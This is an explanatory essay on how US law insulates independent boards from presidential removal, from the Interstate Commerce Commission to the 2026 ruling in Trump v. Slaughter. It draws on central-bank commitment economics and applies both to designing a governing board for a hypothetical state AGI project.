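# Insulating Public Boards from Executive Removal, and Whether It Could Protect an AGI Project

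## What it means to insulate a public board from one official

Legislatures sometimes hand a public power to a board and then restrict the president or minister who might want to dismiss its members. Many central banks work this way, and the US Congress used the same design for commissions that oversee trade, energy, labour relations and nuclear power. Insulation is the general name for the legal and practical arrangements that stop an elected or appointed official from dictating a public body's decisions. The danger it addresses is capture by one official, in which a single person gains effective command of what a board decides. That person may be a president or a minister, but may also be the director of the organisation that the board oversees. (The better-known phrase "regulatory capture" refers to something else, a regulator's deference to the industry it regulates.)

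The Congressional Research Service's *Independence of Federal Financial Regulators* (2023) notes that independence may make policy more technical and less partisan, "for better or worse", but may also make regulators less accountable to elected officials.

### How an ordinary agency answers to the President

The US Constitution vests the executive power, meaning the power to carry out the law, in the President. No president can carry out the law alone, so departments and agencies do the work. The President nominates the head of each one, the Senate confirms the nominee, and the President may then dismiss that person at will, which means for any reason or none. In 1789 James Madison described the result as a "chain of dependence" that runs from the lowest officers to the President and from the President to the public. The majority opinion in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026)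 follows the same reasoning, that voters can hold one person responsible for the government's conduct only if that person can dismiss subordinates. The strong form of this view, that the President must control everyone who exercises executive power, is called unitary executive theory.

Dismissal is a president's most visible means of controlling an agency, but the Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Law Primer* (2014) describes several others. An ordinary agency sends its budget request to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the President's executive office, and OMB may change the figures before Congress sees them. OMB also reviews the agency's draft bills and its officials' testimony to Congress. Under an executive order that President Clinton issued in 1993, it reviews important new regulations before the agency publishes them, partly to check that they are consistent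 with the President's priorities. Unless a statute provides otherwise, the Department of Justice conducts the agency's lawsuits, so the Attorney General can choose which cases to bring and what to argue.

### How Congress meant a commission to differ

An independent agency is a federal body whose leaders Congress has tried to protect from removal at will. In the classic form, several commissioners lead the agency together. They serve fixed terms that end in different years, and no more than a bare majority may come from one political party. The President appoints them with the Senate's consent but may dismiss them only for cause, meaning on grounds set by law, usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Courts have never settled exactly how bad the conduct must be. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has indicated that it meant some kind of misconduct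 and that a policy disagreement with the President is not enough.

These features depend on one another. Long terms give commissioners time to build expertise, and the party limit gives the board at least one member with a reason to object. But a president who may dismiss commissioners at will can cut any term short, and can defeat the party limit by dismissing every member of the other party. Justice Sonia Sotomayor made this point in her dissent from the Supreme Court's ruling, using the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) as her example. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners and left two Republicans in charge.

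Congress sometimes loosened the President's other controls too. It allowed certain agencies to send their budget requests to Congress at the same time as to the President's budget office, and it let several financial regulators testify without having their testimony approved first. The FTC may argue its own case before the Supreme Court if the Solicitor General, the government's usual advocate there, agrees or declines to take the case. Independent agencies were also exempt from the review of new regulations, but only under the 1993 order, so a president could end the exemption with another order, as President Trump did in 2025. Few agencies had all of these protections. The Social Security Administration had a single head rather than a board, yet the President had to pass its budget request to Congress unrevised.

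### The first commissions

Congress created the first national regulatory commission, the Interstate Commerce Commission, in 1887. Many farming districts had only one railway, which could charge what it liked, and in 1886 the Supreme Court had ruled that states could not regulate traffic that crossed their borders. The statute, which the National Archives reproduces in *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)*, already had nearly all the features of later commissions. It provided for five commissioners with six-year terms, except that the first five served two, three, four, five and six years so that the seats would open one at a time. No more than three commissioners could belong to the same party, and none could own railway stock. The President could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

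Although the President could not dismiss a commissioner over a disagreement, the same statute gave members of his cabinet considerable power over the commission. Congress placed it inside the Department of the Interior. The Secretary of the Interior had to approve the commission's staff hires and their pay, provided its offices, and shared approval of its expenses with the chairman. The commission sent its annual report to the Secretary, who passed it on to Congress. The commission also had to ask a federal court to enforce its orders, and the lawyer who pursued the case took direction from the Attorney General.

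The record shows no sign that the Secretary abused this position. A scholar quoted in *Abolishing a Federal Agency* (Hogue 2024) suggests the opposite, reporting that the Secretary twice asked Congress to take the commission out of the department. Congress did so in 1889 and ended the Secretary's supervision. The public administration scholar Louis Brownlow linked the move to a change of president, and the legislative history gives no reason. Whatever the motive, Congress needed a second statute to address forms of control that the removal clause had not touched.

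Congress gave members of the board of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, similar protection in 1913. It reaffirmed that protection in 1935, after witnesses at hearings warned that the party in power might use the bank as a political instrument. The bank's governors now serve fourteen-year terms. In 1914 Congress set up the FTC to prevent unfair methods of competition, with five commissioners, seven-year terms and the removal clause from 1887. Supporters wanted "a continuous policy" that would not change with each new president. The FTC's commissioners at first elected their own chair, but now the President chooses which of them holds the position. President Trump replaced the chair on his first day in office in January 2025, without having to dismiss anyone.

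### Seven ways to control a board

The early history suggests a more general list. An official who wants to command a board can try any of the following.

- Dismissal. The official removes members who resist, or lets it be known that removal is possible, which may be enough to keep the rest in line.
- Appointment. The official fills seats with loyal people as terms end, chooses the chair, or leaves seats empty. Five seats with seven-year terms produce, on average, nearly three vacancies in a four-year presidency, and resignations add to that. Empty seats can also deprive a board of its quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part before it can act.
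- Money. The official cuts the budget, delays payment or attaches conditions. Legislatures can do this too. When members of Congress set out to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission in the 1990s, Hogue recounts, they began by cutting its appropriation.
- Staff. The official decides whom the board may hire and what they earn, or has the power to reassign the people who do its work.
- Information. The official controls what the members learn, or what they may tell the legislature and the public. A board that relies on summaries written by the people it oversees may approve something it would have refused.
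- Physical possession. The official holds the building, the computers, the keys or the passwords, and can act without asking the board or lock its members out.
- Emergency powers. The official declares an emergency, or cites national security, and invokes a law that suspends the ordinary procedure.

For-cause removal protection blocks only the first of these. A president who fully complies with the removal clause can still use the other six, some of them lawfully.

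The FTC's priorities shifted visibly between the Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden administrations, while its removal clause was still in force, which suggests how much influence a president can keep over a protected board. Justice Sotomayor cited those shifts as reassurance, arguing that the clause takes little away from a president who already names the chair and shapes the budget. Someone designing a board to withstand a determined president could read the same shifts as a warning. Both readings have limits, because priorities may change after an election through ordinary appointments, which is how the system is supposed to work. The shifts are evidence of influence but fall well short of showing capture. They do show why scholars distinguish formal independence, which the law provides, from actual independence, which can be seen only in how a board behaves.

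Removal protection still matters, because members who can lose their jobs at any time are in a poor position to fight a budget cut or insist on seeing a document. The Supreme Court observed in 1935 that nobody can rely on a person to stand up to someone who can remove them at will. So removal protection probably has to come first, but the other routes still need separate treatment.

The US Supreme Court has just narrowed this first protection. Since 29 June 2026, under *Trump v. Slaughter*, the President may dismiss FTC commissioners at will, and the same likely now applies to members of dozens of similar commissions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Federal Reserve governors kept their for-cause protection in *Trump v. Cook*, issued the same day, and are the only exception so far, according to the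 Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

### A state AGI project and its board

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. A state AGI project would be a government-owned or government-directed attempt to build AGI through a department, a national laboratory, a state-owned company or contracts with private firms. Its main product would be model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

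An official who captured the FTC could drop cases against friends and bring them against enemies. This would be harmful, but the targets could go to court and a later administration could change course. Capture of an AGI project might be much harder to undo. Governments usually need many people to carry out an order, and those people can refuse, stall or tell a journalist. AI systems that do most cognitive work could replace many of them, which is the worry behind research on AI-enabled coups. A board also cannot recall model weights that somebody has already copied. It is uncertain how likely any of this is, but the risk is reason enough to ask whether the methods Congress developed for railways and banks would work for an AGI project.

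A hypothetical example makes the question easier to work with. Suppose that a legislature gives a state AGI project a governing board of seven members. A director runs the project from day to day but needs the board's approval for three kinds of decision:

- Training runs, the long computations that produce new weights. The board has to decide before the run starts, since afterwards the model exists.
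- Internal use, in which the project's own staff put a model to work before anyone outside has access to it, for instance to help build its successor or to look for weaknesses in computer networks. At this stage very few people know what the model can do, and a director or a president could most easily turn it to private ends.
- Release, which means giving access to anyone outside the project, including other government departments, companies and the public.

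Everything else about the example board is undecided, including who appoints its seven members, how long they serve, who pays for their staff and what legal form the institution takes. The head of the government and the project's director both have an obvious motive to capture the board, and they may be working together.

Even if nobody could dismiss any of the board's seven members, a president could disable a board that needs four for a quorum by leaving four seats empty as terms end. The project would then have to stop if it needed the board's approval to act, but it could continue without the board's oversight if it were allowed to proceed unless the board objected. The director could also control what members learn by choosing the staff who test each new model and sending the board a two-page summary of the results. An engineer with the right passwords could start a training run or copy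 the weights to another site without waiting for a vote.

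## Deciding which powers to insulate and how the board stays answerable

Removal protection takes power away from an elected official, so a legislature needs a good reason to grant it. A reason that justifies insulating one of a board's powers may not justify insulating another. The most precise reason comes from economics, where it helped explain why governments in the 1970s kept promising low inflation and failing to deliver it.

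### Why a well-meaning government breaks its promises

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government can do worse by keeping its freedom to choose, even if it wants exactly what its citizens want. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) gives the example of uninhabited land in the path of tropical storms. The government would rather nobody settled there, because protecting the area costs too much. But once people live there, protecting them becomes the right thing to do. People foresee this, so they settle. If the government could bind itself in advance to refuse help, nobody would settle and it would never have to refuse. Economists call this a time-consistency or commitment problem, meaning that the best plan today is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry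 it out.

Inflation works the same way. Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, built a full account of it, which a slightly simpler version can reproduce. Suppose that society's loss in a given year is

L = ½π² + (λ/2)(x − k)²

Here π is inflation in per cent, and x is the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level. The gap that society would like is k, which is above zero because taxes and unemployment benefits keep employment lower than it should be. The weight λ measures how much society cares about output relative to inflation. Firms and workers agree on wages before they know what inflation will be, so a surprise rise in prices makes labour cheaper and lifts output:

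x = b(π − πᵉ)

where πᵉ is the inflation people expected and b is the gain in output from each point of surprise. By the time the policymaker acts, wages are already fixed and so is πᵉ. The policymaker chooses π to make the loss as small as possible, which means putting the second equation into the first and setting the derivative to zero:

π + λb[b(π − πᵉ) − k] = 0

But people know how the policymaker will choose, so they expect the inflation they get. Putting πᵉ = π removes the surprise and leaves

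π = λbk

With λ = 0.5, b = 1 and k = 4, inflation is 2 per cent. Output stays at its normal level, so the inflation brings no benefit, and society's loss is 6 rather than the 4 it would have been with zero inflation. Promising zero inflation would not solve the problem. If people believed the promise, inflation of about 1.3 per cent would raise output and cut the loss to about 2.7, so a policymaker who cares about society would break it. The temptation ends only at 2 per cent, where the harm from a little more inflation equals the benefit of the extra output.

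Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed handing the decision to a central banker who cares less about output than society does. A banker with λ = 0.1 delivers inflation of 0.4 per cent and reduces society's loss to 4.08, measured by society's own weights. This works only if the government cannot dismiss or instruct the banker, since otherwise the old λ applies again.

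The drawback of a stricter banker appears when a shock hits. An oil shock might cut output by 3 points if the bank did nothing. A banker with society's λ would let inflation rise by an extra point and hold the fall in output to 2 points. The stricter banker would allow only about 0.3 points of extra inflation, and output would fall by 2.7. Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite weight. According to *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, a legislature may do better still by setting the target for an ordinary banker than by appointing an unusually strict one, at least when one year's unemployment does not carry over into the next. In the example, a banker with the ordinary λ of 0.5 who was told to aim for minus 2 per cent inflation would deliver zero and still cushion shocks as society wants.

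Barro and Gordon stressed that the policymaker in their model has the same aims as society, so their result supports insulation as a guard against temptation. Capture by one official who wants something society does not is a cruder problem, and guarding against it needs a different argument.

### The democratic objection

In *The Federalist 70* (1788), Alexander Hamilton argued for a single president over one who had to share power with a council. His main objection to sharing power was that it "tends to conceal faults, and destroy responsibility". A leader could say the council had overruled him, and the council could say it had been too divided to do better. Hamilton had seen this in New York, where the governor nominated officials and a council approved them. After some scandalous appointments, the governor blamed the council, the council blamed the governor's nominations, and the public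 could not tell who was at fault. The example board and its director would share decisions in much the same way.

Hamilton also rejected the idea that power is safer in several hands. He argued that a group small enough for "an artful leader" to unite is more dangerous than one person, because its members pool their influence while the public watches each of them less closely. The councils proposed at the time had six to twelve members, and he thought even twelve were too few to stop a leader from uniting them. His objection would also apply to the example board, which has seven members.

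Elena Kagan, then a law professor and now a Supreme Court justice, gave the modern form of the argument in *Presidential Administration* (Kagan 2001), which defended President Clinton's habit of publicly directing agencies and presenting their work as his own. She argued that presidential control makes government more transparent, because people find a bureaucracy very hard to understand but can see a president and assign blame or credit. She also argued that elections give a president a reason to care what the general public wants. A first-term president needs votes, and a second-term president still needs public support to get anything done or to help a chosen successor. Kagan qualified both points, writing that the Reagan White House had often tried to hide its influence over agencies and that election results rarely prove support for particular policies.

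The *Slaughter* majority turned similar reasoning about blame into a constitutional rule. Kagan did not go that far in her article, which accepted that Congress has broad power to insulate agencies from the President, and she joined the dissent in 2026.

Insulation may also make voters less demanding. In Dziuda and Pflueger's (2025) *A Model of Politics and the Central Bank*, voters are more willing to re-elect a poor government when they know a strict central bank will contain the inflation it causes. Data from 21 developed countries between 1980 and 1998 fit the prediction: leaders won re-election more often where the central bank's mandate put more weight on price stability. This correlation across a small group of countries cannot show that voters reasoned this way. Still, voters might plausibly take more of a chance on a reckless leader if they trusted an AGI board to prevent the worst.

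Dziuda and Pflueger also explain why politicians who create an insulated body may later pressure it. A strict central banker helps them win elections in general, but they still find a little extra stimulus attractive just before a particular election. President Reagan publicly supported Paul Volcker, the Federal Reserve chairman known for fighting inflation, and reappointed him in 1983. Yet he and his team had pressed Volcker at least once not to raise interest rates before the 1982 midterm elections.

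### Two replies

Supporters of insulation answer that an elected legislature creates the board, chooses its purpose and can change the statute. In a Supreme Court dissent, Justice Sotomayor likewise argued that for more than a century Congress had held the primary say over whether commissions should have some insulation. But this argument is weaker when the board's mandate is vague. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, points out in an essay for The Regulatory Review, *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, that Congress has strong incentives to delegate without setting clear goals. If a statute tells a board only to act "in the public interest", its members have to make the political choices themselves, and voters cannot remove them for it.

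The other reply is that a check on one official can serve democracy. Kagan's argument assumes that the president needs public approval and that the public can see what the president does. Both assumptions may fail if a powerful model is used secretly and internally, particularly if AI systems have replaced the officials whose cooperation a president would otherwise need.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers an extreme case of this worry, in which AI progress becomes so fast that the first AGI project turns into a de facto world government. The research note tentatively concludes that it would then be extremely important to keep the project from becoming an autocracy, and it favours a coalition of democratic governments, so that the others could resist if one turned authoritarian. It also points out that the most obvious arrangement would give the project's governing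 board the final word on how its AGI behaves. Seven unelected people with so much authority would be a democratic problem too, so it matters a great deal which powers the board holds.

### Tucker's tests, applied to AGI

Tucker's book *Unelected Power* (2018) sets conditions for handing a power to a body that neither the executive nor the legislature controls from day to day. He does not think that expertise is enough, because experts can advise while elected politicians decide. What justifies insulation, in his view, is the need to make a believable commitment to a goal that most people share. Four of his tests do most of the work:

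- The legislature can state the goal clearly enough for people to check whether the body is meeting it.
- Society's preferences about the matter are reasonably stable.
- Elected politicians have trouble committing to the policy.
- The body will not have to make big choices about distribution or society's values, or choices that materially shift political power.

Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints the full list, which includes three further conditions. The body's tools should work reliably, and outside experts should be able to judge them. The legislature should be able to monitor the results. The members should value their reputations enough to stick to the goal.

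Even central banks do not fully pass the fourth test. Lippi and Swank, in *Do Policymakers' Distributional Desires Lead to an Inflationary Bias?*, found that inflation and output growth have significant effects on the distribution of income. The test therefore cannot exclude every decision with distributional effects, only those that are mainly about who gets what. Tucker applies it this way to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. He thinks the commission is rightly not fully insulated, because it has to trade competing values against one another.

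The power to approve training runs comes closest to passing. A legislature could forbid any run above a stated size until the project has finished certain tests on the previous model and secured the place where it will keep the new weights. People disagree about how much delay is worthwhile, but few want the project to lose control of a model. The commitment problem is severe because a government can sincerely promise to wait for the tests, then be tempted to go ahead when a rival country seems close behind or an election is near. At that point the drawbacks of waiting are obvious and the risk of going ahead is not. A decision to wait affects who leads in AI, but it does not hand out money or rights.

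When a model is being considered for release, deciding whether it has passed its safety tests is much like deciding about training runs, but deciding who then gets access, and at what price, is largely about distribution. Tucker draws a similar line for central banks, saying they should not try to steer credit to particular borrowers. The example board could set the safety conditions for access and leave elected politicians to decide whether hospitals, exporters or the army get it first.

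Most decisions about military use fail the test for insulation. When to use force is a question of basic values, and no legislature could reduce it to a goal that outsiders can check. But military use also raises a serious commitment problem, the closest AGI parallel to inflation expectations. Forethought warns that countries outside the project might steal model weights, take short cuts on safety or even attack if they expect the project to dominate them. A promise to respect their sovereignty prevents this only if they believe it, and a promise to the country's own citizens that nobody will turn the model on them also has to be believed to work. The only part worth insulating is therefore a few prohibitions that the legislature writes itself, such as a ban on using the model against courts, elections or the legislature. The board would decide whether a proposed use breaks one of them, and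 elected leaders would keep the rest of defence policy.

The power to share out the benefits fails the fourth test outright. Most democracies leave taxes to elected politicians, and distributing an AGI project's profits raises the same questions, possibly on a much larger scale. Forethought wants countries outside the project to receive major benefits. A legislature or a treaty could set their share by formula, and the board would at most confirm that the project had paid it.

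The last part of the fourth test, about shifting political power, is the hardest to satisfy. Read strictly, it might exclude every decision on this list, since control of AGI could shift political power whoever has it. But keeping a decision from a board does not leave it to ordinary politics if one official would then make it in secret. This seems a good reason to relax the test for a power to refuse, but not for a power to command, because a board that can only refuse cannot start a training run or deploy a model by itself. Its members might still trade approvals for favours, and a needless refusal could delay a useful medicine. If an official captures such a board, the country is roughly where it would have been without one, though perhaps with a false sense of security.

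### Whether AGI has anything like an inflation target

The public can see within a few years whether a central bank is failing by comparing the inflation rate, which statisticians outside the bank publish, with the bank's target. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether an AGI project is safe.

Financial stability is probably a better comparison than inflation. Money and Banking notes that US law does not quantify the Federal Reserve's goal of keeping the financial system resilient, that much of the relevant information is confidential, and that nobody can yet reliably predict how effective the newer tools will be. Tucker suggests that legislators could state how often they would tolerate a crisis like that of 2008. They could likewise state the highest acceptable probability of losing control of an AGI system. But a few years without an incident would be weak evidence that the project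 was meeting that limit, and strong evidence might come too late.

A legislature could instead set procedural targets. The project would have to account for every copy of the weights, get approval before every large training run and log every internal use. Outsiders can check all of these, but a project could comply perfectly and still build something dangerous. Central banks had a similar problem under the gold standard, when their task was to exchange currency for gold at a fixed price. Fischer (1988), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy*, observes that this goal was clear and mostly within their power, but that meeting it did not necessarily make the economy more stable.

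Procedural targets are still worth having because they let outsiders see whether the board is doing its job. Where goals conflict, Tucker would have the legislature rank them. For example, it might rank preventing any one person from gaining sole control of a model above finishing quickly.

### Ways to keep the board answerable, and what they cost

Of the ways to keep a board answerable, a narrow mandate reduces its insulation the least and may even add some, since a member under pressure can reply that the statute does not allow what is being asked. Fischer describes a range of central bank mandates. At one end, the bank has wide powers and orders to promote economic well-being. At the other, it must buy government bonds every week so that its holdings grow by a fixed percentage a year. The second bank is easy to judge but cannot respond to anything unexpected. A narrow mandate is also easy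 to evade. If the example board's approval covers only "training runs", the director may relabel the next one as an update to an existing model.

Publishing reasons and recording votes partly addresses Hamilton's complaint about blame. If the director's proposal, each member's vote and the reasons for it are on record, nobody can plausibly claim that somebody else decided. Tucker would also have an agency publish in advance the principles it intends to follow, and afterwards release data that outsiders can use to check its forecasts. But a president can also use the record of votes to see exactly whom to press. Some reasons would also reveal dangerous technical details, so a legislative committee might have to read the full version while the public sees an edited one.

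Hearings let legislators question members directly. According to The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018), Tucker thinks politicians who believe an agency is failing should have to object publicly and explicitly. Open criticism does little harm to a board's independence, but private demands do more, particularly from legislators who also control its budget. The *Slaughter* majority argued that freedom from the President often results only in "increased subservience to congressional direction". That seems too sweeping, but a board freed from presidential control could certainly come under congressional control instead.

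Under a sunset clause, the board's powers expire on a set date unless the legislature renews them. Forethought favours something similar, an explicitly temporary arrangement that the participating governments must renegotiate after some years, as the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. People will know more about AGI by then, which is a strong reason not to fix its governance permanently now. But as the date approaches, board members will feel pressure to please whoever controls the renewal, and an official who wants the board gone only has to block the renewal vote. If the board's veto expires while the project continues, the director can run the project without the board's check. The project's authority to train and use new models should therefore expire on the same day.

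A legislative override lets elected politicians reverse a particular decision. *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* describes a 1992 model by Lohmann in which the government can overrule a strict central banker if it accepts a penalty for doing so. The banker then responds proportionately more to large shocks than to small ones, which reduces the main drawback of Rogoff's proposal. The danger for an AGI board is that an official may exaggerate a crisis to make the threat of an override believable. Tucker would have the statute spell out any such power and require politicians to use it openly.

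In the United States, Congress would need a new statute to override the board, and the President could veto it. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a procedure that let one chamber of Congress overturn an executive decision, because the Constitution requires both chambers to act and to present the result to the President. A president who had captured the board could therefore use the veto to protect a bad approval from a majority in Congress that opposed it.

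Audit interferes less if the auditors report to the legislature and cannot change decisions. They could check the project's computing records against the board's approvals for runs that nobody authorised. But they would need access to some of the project's most sensitive information, so a president who chose the auditors would gain a new way to learn about the project and perhaps a pretext for accusing board members of misconduct.

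As Justice Sotomayor points out in her dissent, the only removal power the US Constitution expressly grants is impeachment, which belongs to Congress and covers all civil officers. Because the House must bring charges and two thirds of the Senate must vote to convict, impeachment threatens a board's independence very little, but it also offers little control over a board that is merely careless. It also comes after the fact, when the project may already have released the weights.

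The legislature needs a chance to react before an irreversible decision takes effect. Kydland and Prescott saw merit in laws that require a delay before policy decisions take effect. The law could likewise require the example board to notify a legislative committee some weeks before a release, and could let any amendment that weakened the board take effect only after the next election. Each delay would also slow urgent decisions and give officials who wanted to avoid the wait a reason to declare an emergency.

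## Checking whether the Constitution allows removal protection

A legislature may have good reasons to insulate a power but find that its constitution forbids the usual method. The US Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment, so the law on a president's power to dismiss officials comes mainly from a century of Supreme Court cases. Until June 2026, those cases allowed Congress to protect commissioners from removal in some circumstances. Congress now has very little power to do so, and the exceptions that a drafter might still use come from the same cases.

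### A postmaster and a trade commissioner

President Wilson dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that an 1876 statute required. Myers sued for back pay and lost. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), Chief Justice Taft, a former president, reasoned that presidents depend on subordinates to carry out the laws and must be able to remove those they can no longer answer for. Taft also relied on the "Decision of 1789", when the first Congress accepted that the President could dismiss the heads of the departments it was creating. The 1876 statute required the Senate's consent but did not limit the grounds for dismissal, so, as the Congressional Research Service notes, *Myers* did not address for-cause protection.

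*Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) upheld removal protection for FTC commissioners. William Humphrey, whom President Hoover had appointed to the FTC, was a conservative who had publicly called the agency "an instrument of oppression". President Roosevelt asked him to resign. Humphrey refused, and Roosevelt dismissed him in a one-line letter that gave no cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The Court ruled unanimously for the estate. Justice Sutherland wrote that the FTC exercised "no part of the executive power". He reasoned that it helped Congress by writing reports and the courts by recommending antitrust remedies, and that its cases against companies were partly "quasi-legislative" and partly "quasi-judicial".

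That description did not really fit the FTC even in 1935, when the agency could already investigate companies, make rules and bring enforcement actions. Congress later relied on it to create dozens of similar commissions.

The Court applied *Humphrey's* to only one other commission. *Wiener v. United States* (1958) concerned the War Claims Commission, which decided claims by Americans imprisoned or interned by the enemy during the Second World War. The justices were again unanimous, but most of the opinion dealt with whether the statute limited the President's removal power at all, and only one paragraph dealt with the Constitution.

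### How the exception shrank

In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Court voted seven to one to uphold for-cause protection for an independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigated suspected crimes by senior officials. The decision at first seemed to expand removal protection. Chief Justice Rehnquist set aside the old labels and asked whether the protection interfered too much with the President's own constitutional duties. But his opinion also conceded that the FTC's powers, even as they stood in 1935, would now count as executive "at least to some degree", which contradicted the premise of *Humphrey's*. Because the independent counsel was an inferior officer, the case offered little to replace that premise as a basis for protecting commissioners.

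*Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) concerned a board that supervises the auditors of listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could dismiss the board's members only for cause, and the Court assumed that the President could dismiss SEC commissioners only for cause, although no statute says so. The Court struck down this double protection, under which the President could neither dismiss a board member nor freely dismiss the commissioners who had kept that member in place.

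*Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) ended for-cause protection for an agency with a single director. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Alito and Kavanaugh suggested that Congress could fix the problem by making the bureau a multimember commission. Six years later, all three were in the majority that ruled out this fix, so a drafter should be wary of relying on a suggestion in an opinion when designing an institution.

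### The 2025 emergency orders

President Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board a week into his second term. A district court reinstated her, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend that ruling because *Humphrey's* was still binding. The Supreme Court then suspended the ruling in *Trump v. Wilcox*, saying the government was likely to show that the board exercised "considerable executive power".

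In its order, the Court also found that the government risked more harm if a dismissed officer kept exercising executive power than a wrongfully dismissed officer risked by being out of work (quoted in California Insider's *Federal Appeals Court Upholds Trump's Firing of Labor Board Members*). That comparison leaves out people who depend on the board. Wilcox's dismissal had left it without a quorum, and NOTUS reports that a significant backlog of cases built up.

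The Court's emergency orders also let the President dismiss members of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, and of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the body at issue in *Trump v. Boyle*, according to the ABA Journal. On 22 September 2025 the Court allowed Rebecca Slaughter's dismissal from the FTC to stand for the time being, and agreed to decide her case before the appeals court had finished with it. Good Morning America (2025) quotes an objection that *Humphrey's* still controlled "until the deed is done". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* (2025) reports that the D.C. Circuit also ruled against the labour and merit board members in December, days before the Supreme Court heard Slaughter's case.

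Slaughter lost her job in March 2025 and got a final ruling in June 2026. For most of those fifteen months, the President had the commission he wanted, regardless of the statute. An AGI project could train several new models in that time, so a board that relies on eventually winning in court may win too late.

### The test in *Trump v. Slaughter*

On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled by six votes to three that the FTC's removal clause was unconstitutional. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that all that survived of *Humphrey's* was the observation that a body with no executive power need not answer to the President in this way, and that the Court overruled anything more. A drafter can turn the opinion into a short series of questions about a proposed body:

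1. Does it make rules that bind private parties? The FTC decides, for example, which business practices count as "unfair or deceptive".
2. Does it investigate companies or people and decide cases against them itself?
3. Does it sue in court on behalf of the United States?
4. Does it carry out a law against private parties in some other way, for instance by granting or refusing licences?

If the answer to any of these is yes, the President can probably dismiss the body's leaders at will. The FTC has the first three powers, so the Court did not have to decide whether one of them alone would be enough. But the majority called each of them executive, and said the Court had long ago abandoned the idea that a power can be only partly executive. It also treated a rule protecting agencies with "some executive power, but not a lot" as an example of the confusion *Humphrey's* had caused. Party balance,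 expertise and the number of members make no difference.

Answering no to all four questions does not guarantee that the Constitution allows removal protection, because the questions come from a case about a regulator. The majority ends with a broader rule, that anyone within the President's "general administrative control" must be removable at will.

### What the Court left open

Some bodies that Congress creates have no executive power. The Supreme Court cited the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University as examples of congressionally chartered organisations, and said that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work. An earlier case, *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), distinguishes gathering information for Congress, which may be non-executive, from deciding when to sue, which is executive.

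The Court also left open the possibility of removal protection for functions that have historically sat outside the executive branch, giving the Federal Reserve as its example. It made a similar reservation for judges of courts such as the Tax Court, which Congress created without the life tenure that Article III of the Constitution gives ordinary federal judges. Justice Thomas did not join the part of the opinion containing these reservations. Justice Sotomayor doubted that the exception for such courts was consistent with the majority's reasoning, since the majority regards executive agencies' decisions in individual cases as executive power.

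The opinion does not settle whether Congress can protect inferior officers, who are supervised by someone below the President, from removal. In 1886 the Court held in *United States v. Perkins* that Congress could protect an inferior officer whom a department head had appointed. A current case may show how much of that holding still applies. The Department of Justice dismissed Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch, whom the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) *Case Report for March 27, 2026* (2026) describes as permanently employed assistant chief immigration judges. The MSPB upheld the dismissals on 20 March 2026, reversing one of its own administrative judges, according to Federal News Network's *Fired DOJ immigration judges granted rare full-court appellate hearing* (2026).

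Government Executive (2026) explains that, under the board's test, Congress may protect inferior officers only if they have limited duties and make no policy. The judges' lawyers reply that the board turned a description from a case about principal officers into a rule that splits inferior officers into two tiers. Several members of Congress support the judges in a brief, summarised in the Office of Senator Van Hollen's *Federal Workforce Caucus Co-Chairs File Amicus Brief Defending Civil Service Protections*. The brief argues that *Slaughter* does not control the case and that the board's reasoning could reach many other career employees. The full Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit took the case in June. In August, CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test of presidential power* (2026) reported that the court would consider it in the autumn.

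By the time it ruled, the merit board had lost its own protection. It had two members, both Republicans, according to Bloomberg Government's *Agency Judges' Job Protections Take Hit in Boost for Trump Power*, and the President had dismissed a third, Cathy Harris. There is no evidence that fear of dismissal decided the case. But an AGI project's safety testers would probably take their complaints to the same board, and if the board's test stands, testers with real discretion might have no protection to enforce.

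A legislature could not save the example board by making its seven members inferior officers, because the members would keep their jobs but lose the final say. Somebody would have to supervise them, probably a department head with power to reverse their decisions, and the President could dismiss that person at will.

### The argument over history and practice

Justice Sotomayor's dissent, which Justices Kagan and Jackson joined, disputes the majority's history. Parliament often limited the English Crown's power to dismiss officials, and she found no sign that the framers meant to give a president more removal power than the Crown had. In her account, the question in 1789 was whether the President needed the Senate's consent to dismiss officials, and no version of the bill said that Congress could not limit the grounds for dismissal. She also pointed to the Sinking Fund Commission of 1790,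 which managed the national debt. Its five members included the Vice President and the Chief Justice, whom no president could dismiss.

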